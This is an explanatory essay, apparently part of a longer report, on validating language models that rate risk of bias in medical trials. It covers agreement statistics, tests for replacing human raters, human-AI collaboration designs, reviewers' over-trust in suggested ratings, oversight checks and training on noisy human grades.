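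Even a model that is as accurate as a person may be a poor replacement for one, because a second or third rater is meant to catch the others' mistakes. If three people are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 89.6% of the time (0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2). If a model that is also right 80% of the time replaces one of them, but always votes the same way as one of the other two, those two votes decide the majority, which is then right only 80% of the time. In a milder case, each rater is still right 80% of the time, but one trial in ten misleads all of them and their other errors are independent. The majority is then right about 87% of the time, and adding more raters of the same kind cannot raise this above 90%.

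A model can also spread its errors more widely than a person can. A strict reviewer affects only the reviews they work on. *The methodological quality of 176,620 randomized controlled trials* relied on a single program, RobotReviewer, for all its risk-of-bias ratings, so any tendency the program had learned would affect the whole collection. The paper cites 39% to 91% agreement between RobotReviewer and people, depending on the domain, compared with 71% to 85% between people.

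### When low agreement does not count against a model

If each person is right only 65% of the time, a perfect model would agree with them on 65% of trials, and all of the disagreement would come from the people's mistakes. Two such people would agree with each other on 54.5% of trials if their errors were independent.

The rate at which people agree with each other can be a misleading benchmark for a model, because people can share mistakes. Suppose two people each misjudge 20 of 100 trials, and 15 of these are the same trials. They agree with each other on 90 trials, but a model that makes no mistakes agrees with each of them on only 80, so a researcher who required it to match the human rate would reject it.

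Low agreement can also come from different thresholds or from which people the model is compared with. For example, ChatGPT o3 agreed more with the panel that Gandhi and colleagues assembled than with the original reviewers.

Low agreement with a person still limits how good a model can be. If a model disagrees with a person on 49 of 100 trials, and the person is wrong on at most 20, the model must be wrong on at least 29. This calculation requires an independent reason to trust the person. Such a reason often exists for simple facts, such as how many patients dropped out, because anyone can check them. The reason to trust the person is much weaker for the overall RoB 2 judgement.

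### Tests for replacing a rater

In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) proposed a statistical test for comparing models with people more carefully. It needs at least three people and 50 to 100 items. The test leaves out each person in turn and compares how well the model and that person agree with the others. The model gets a small allowance because it is cheaper, and it passes if it does well enough against at least half of the people.

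That test needs the same people to rate every item. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It takes three human ratings of each item, swaps one for the model's, and checks how the swap changes agreement across many random samples. By default, the swap may increase disagreement by at most 10%. If the human raters' agreement is 0.60 on Krippendorff's alpha, their disagreement is 0.40, so agreement may fall no lower than 0.56.

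With a prompt that asked for reasoning first, models passed the test in 71 of 201 model-dataset pairings (35%), and the results depended mainly on the task. One dataset consisted of image labels with known right answers. On that dataset, eight of the nine set-ups that were at least as accurate as people passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. This is good evidence that the test can work, but people labelled 94% of those images correctly, which left few errors for a model to share. None of the 20 datasets involved appraising medical evidence.

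Omar and colleagues also simulated a bias that people and the model shared, and the test still passed less accurate models less than 5% of the time. But they count shared bias as a limitation of every test based on human ratings. Enough of it can make a bad model look better than a perfect one, as the table above shows.

The test is also unreliable when people hardly agree. In the simulations, a model that answered at random began to pass when human agreement fell below an alpha of 0.1, so Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only if alpha is at least 0.2. Minozzi's four raters agreed less than that on the overall RoB 2 judgement, with a κ of 0.16, though κ and alpha are not quite the same measure. A team with agreement this low would have to write instructions that help its raters agree before it could use the test.

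Reviews usually have two raters, but both tests need three. Minozzi's raters took an average of 28 minutes per trial, so three people would need a combined 140 hours to rate 100 trials with RoB 2. The result would apply only to the model, prompt and kind of trial tested.

### People and models rating together

*Benchmarking Human-AI Collaboration for Common Evidence Appraisal Tools* (Woelfle, Hirt and colleagues, 2024) tested a design in which one person and one model rate each item separately. If the two agree, their rating stands; otherwise a second person decides.

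They tried this with five models from 2023 and 2024 and three tools. PRISMA covers how fully a systematic review reports its methods, AMSTAR covers how sound those methods are, and PRECIS-2 covers how closely a trial resembles ordinary care. With Claude 2 and PRISMA, the person and the model gave the same rating for 65% of items, and 96% of those ratings matched the human consensus. The person alone matched it for 89% of all items. The 96% and the 89% are not comparable, because the 96% leaves out the items that people and models find hardest.

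A more useful measure is how many of the person's errors the model's disagreement revealed. The published counts for Claude 2 show this number, if any departure from the consensus is treated as an error.

| Tool | Items on which person and model differed | Share of the person's errors among those items |
|---|---|---|
| PRISMA | 35% | 74% |
| AMSTAR | 39% | 63% |
| PRECIS-2 | 75% | 80% |

Checking a random 35% of items would catch about 35% of the errors. The model therefore helped substantially with PRISMA, somewhat with AMSTAR, and hardly at all with PRECIS-2.

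Each person was compared with a consensus that came partly from their own ratings, which can make people look more accurate than they are. On PRECIS-2, the two people agreed on only 57% of items. If they had settled every disagreement by tossing a coin, each would have matched the consensus about 78% of the time. They matched it 75% and 73% of the time, so these figures are little evidence that either person was usually right.

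Woelfle and colleagues acknowledge that the design may also save less work than the percentages suggest. PRISMA has 27 items, so a second person would have to decide roughly nine of them in a typical review, and would need to read much of the review to do so.

Woelfle and colleagues also combined nine ratings of each item from the five models, without a human rating. On PRISMA, all nine ratings were the same for 26% of items, and 88% of these matched the consensus. The models' average accuracy was about 67%. Nine independent raters with that accuracy would all agree on only about 3% of yes-or-no items, but would be right on nearly all of those. The models evidently shared many errors, partly because four of them rated everything twice. A reviewer should therefore not treat nine matching ratings as nine independent confirmations.

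### Over-trust in a suggested rating

A person can act as an independent check only if they rate without seeing the model's answer. Many tools instead show a suggested rating for the person to accept or change. *Accuracy and Efficiency of Machine Learning-Assisted Risk-of-Bias Assessments* (Arno and colleagues, 2022) reports a randomised trial of this approach using RobotReviewer, an older program. Reviewers got either a form RobotReviewer had filled in or a blank one. Fifteen review teams joined and seven finished, with 145 studies between them.

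Assessments were accurate 88.8% of the time with the program and 90.2% without it, a difference of −1.4 percentage points (95% interval −9.3 to 6.5). That met the trial's standard for accuracy with the program being no worse than without it. The program saved 1.4 minutes per assessment on average, but the interval ran from 5.2 minutes saved to 2.4 minutes lost.

Reviewers can trust a program's suggestions too much even when their average accuracy doesn't change. Suppose reviewers are right 90% of the time without help, and 70% of the program's suggestions are right. A right suggestion raises their accuracy to 95%, and a wrong one lowers it to 78%. Their average accuracy stays at about 90%, but their error rate more than doubles when a suggestion is wrong.

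The harm from wrong suggestions can be much larger than that. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust. When a later suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. People who rate trials can look up the relevant passage, which may partly protect them, but checking a RoB 2 rating properly can take half an hour. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, people defer more when an answer is harder to check, and explanations from the AI do not reliably help.

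Doctors do catch some kinds of error. In a randomised trial reported in *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, general cardiologists found clinically significant false statements in 6.5% of responses from AMIE, a medical model. They caught most of these errors when overseeing the model, and the doctors and model together made fewer errors overall. But an invented heart finding is probably easier to notice than a debatable judgement about missing data.

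In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) report an experiment in which 410 participants labeled text, producing more than 7,000 labels. Suggestions from a model did not make the participants faster, but they felt more confident and often adopted the suggested label. Models scored significantly higher when evaluated against these labels.

When a person copies a model's labels, agreement between them can rise even though the model hasn't improved. If the person is right 80% of the time and the model 70%, with independent errors and two possible labels, they agree 62% of the time. If the person copies the model on a random half of the items, agreement rises to 81%, but the person's accuracy falls to 75%.

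Evidence about RoB 2 itself is limited. In *ROBOTO2* (Chintalapati, Lai and colleagues, 2025), experts rated 276 children's trials with suggestions from GPT-3.5. They replaced 42.4% of its answers, but this doesn't show how many of the answers they kept were wrong. They rated 47 of the trials (17%) as high risk, while the model alone would have rated 101 (37%) as high risk. The published totals imply that experts working by hand rated 109 of 245 other trials (44%) as high risk. The tool may not explain the gap between the two groups of experts, because different people rated different trials, but we would not expect this gap if the experts using the tool had simply followed the stricter model.

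Chintalapati and colleagues did not measure whether the suggestions influenced the experts. No one appears to have published an experiment on how often people rating risk of bias or certainty of evidence accept wrong suggestions from a language model.

### What an overseer can do

The simplest precaution is to have people rate the studies before they see the models' output. Two authors did this in Balan and colleagues' 2026 review of nerve stimulation for long covid. A similar review, *Efficacy and Safety of Vagus Nerve Stimulation for Hospitalized COVID-19 Patients*, instead merged ratings from four AI systems and passed the result to people for review. Rating first takes up the time the model was supposed to save. A team could do it for a random fifth of its trials and use the results to decide how closely to check the rest, but a rare kind of flaw may not turn up in the sample.

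An overseer can also check the model's steps and quotations. Software can apply RoB 2's rules to the model's answers, as ROBOTO2 does, and confirm that quotations come from the article. Woelfle and colleagues found a median match of 99% between quotations and the original text. But a real quotation may not support the rating, and it can't show what the model overlooked. The three paragraphs ROBOTO2 retrieved included the passage an expert chose only 46% of the time. Other paragraphs may contain the same facts, but someone who reads only those three is relying on the software's selection.

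Separate rules for each domain would let people concentrate on the judgements where models do badly. Van der Kuil, Messina Coimbra and colleagues (2026), in *Using Human-LLM Disagreement to Improve Checklist-Based Quality Appraisal*, had five models apply a 21-item checklist for studies that track groups of people over time. Average agreement with experts ranged from about 10% on one item to nearly 100% on others. When only the high-agreement items were totalled, the models ranked studies much as the experts did, with correlations of 0.58 to 0.93. With the low-agreement items, some correlations were close to zero or negative. A team could let a model rate the high-agreement items and have people rate the low-agreement ones. But high agreement can come from shared errors or from one answer being very common. The team should also choose the items using different studies from those it will rate.

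Disagreement can also reveal badly written checklist items. Van der Kuil and colleagues revised the checklist where models and experts differed, and Fleiss' κ among the five models and the expert rose from 0.41 to 0.60 on the same papers. Some of this gain probably came from dropping four troublesome items. Other items were arguably clear before the revision. For one, the language models had to judge whether a paper reported group sizes "for all models tested" (here, statistical models), and they often answered yes when the paper reported them for only some. Splitting that item in two makes it easier to answer, but may hide a weakness in how the language models read that will matter elsewhere.

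A team can test both the model and its overseer by planting flaws. It might take the report of a sound trial, change the share of patients who dropped out from 3% to 25%, and see whether the model's rating changes. It could also measure over-trust directly by giving reviewers some deliberately wrong suggestions and counting how many they correct. Small tests leave a lot of doubt, because a model that catches all 30 planted flaws could still be missing almost 10% of flaws of that kind. The test also covers only flaws that somebody thought of, and an edited report may contain inconsistencies that make the planted flaw easier to find than a real one.

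Where possible, an overseer should score ratings against later trials or other known outcomes. This is the only one of these checks that does not depend on human ratings or on flaws the tester made up. The check works better for grades of a body of evidence than for single trials, because a badly run trial can reach the right answer by luck. The overseer also has to hide the later result from the model, which may have learned it in training. Large later trials are slow to arrive, and the score may not apply to treatments nobody studied again.

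### Training on human grades

The same problems affect models that learn from human ratings, but a model can be more accurate than those ratings if their errors are random. If raters mislabel a random 20% of trials, about 800 of 1,000 similar flawed trials will still be labeled "flawed". A model that learns the most common label for such trials will get all 1,000 right, although it will score only about 80% when tested against equally noisy labels.

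Random errors make a rare label less reliable than a common one. Suppose 10% of trials are flawed, and raters mislabel 20% of the flawed trials and 20% of the sound ones. Of all trials, 8% are flawed and labeled correctly, and 18% are sound but labeled flawed, so only 31% of the "flawed" labels are correct. A team should have people recheck the "flawed" labels before training a model to find flawed trials.

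More data can't remove a habit that the raters share. If they rate every unblinded trial as high risk, even when the outcome is death from any cause, the model learns the same bad rule from each new example. The model may then do very well in a test against ratings from the same people.

Keeping each person's rating as well as the consensus would help developers notice such problems. A consensus of "high risk" doesn't show whether three raters agreed immediately or one of them gave in. With the separate ratings, developers can train a model to predict what share of raters would call a trial high risk. If two in three would, a model trained with the Brier score gets the best expected score by predicting 67%, and an overseer can send such divided cases to people. The 67% estimates how raters would vote, which may differ from the probability that the trial is biased.

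Knowing who gave each rating also lets developers separate strict raters from lenient ones. In simulations by Omar and colleagues, a model could pass their test by following the larger of two groups with different views. They suggest running the test separately for each group when both views matter. In evidence grading, one group might lower a rating for any lack of blinding, and the other only when it could affect the outcome.

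A team with a budget for 300 ratings can label 300 trials once or 100 trials three times. The larger set may be better for training if the errors are random, because the model averages over many similar trials. The case for three ratings is stronger for testing, because in the example above a perfect model would match the majority of three raters 89.6% of the time, but a single rater only 80% of the time.

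Developers should also record whether a rater had seen a model's suggestion. Chintalapati and colleagues published their 276 assisted assessments but sensibly kept them out of the evaluation. Reviewers who publish assisted ratings without saying so could make later models look more accurate than they are.

### Current guidance for reviewers

In November 2025, four organisations that support evidence reviews (Cochrane, JBI, the Campbell Collaboration and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence) jointly issued the *Position statement on artificial intelligence (AI) use in evidence synthesis* (2025). The statement makes reviewers ultimately responsible for their review, including the decision to use AI. Cochrane also expects them to report their use of AI openly. According to NYMC's *AI Use in Evidence Synthesis*, a library's summary of the statement, reviewers must demonstrate that AI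 will not compromise the review.

The four organisations support the aims of RAISE (Responsible use of AI in Evidence Synthesis). According to the statement (Flemyng, 2025), RAISE has separate recommendations for different roles, including reviewers, methods specialists and AI development teams. Cochrane lists three RAISE papers, which cover recommendations for practice, building and evaluating tools, and selecting and using them.

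It is harder to decide what would show that a tool is safe to use. The agenda for a National Academies session on RAISE included the question of what counts as "acceptable validation". For risk-of-bias ratings, a team could report how the model and each person rated the same trials, whether the people rated first, and how many planted flaws each missed. Readers could then judge how useful the model is for that review without treating any one person's ratings as correct.
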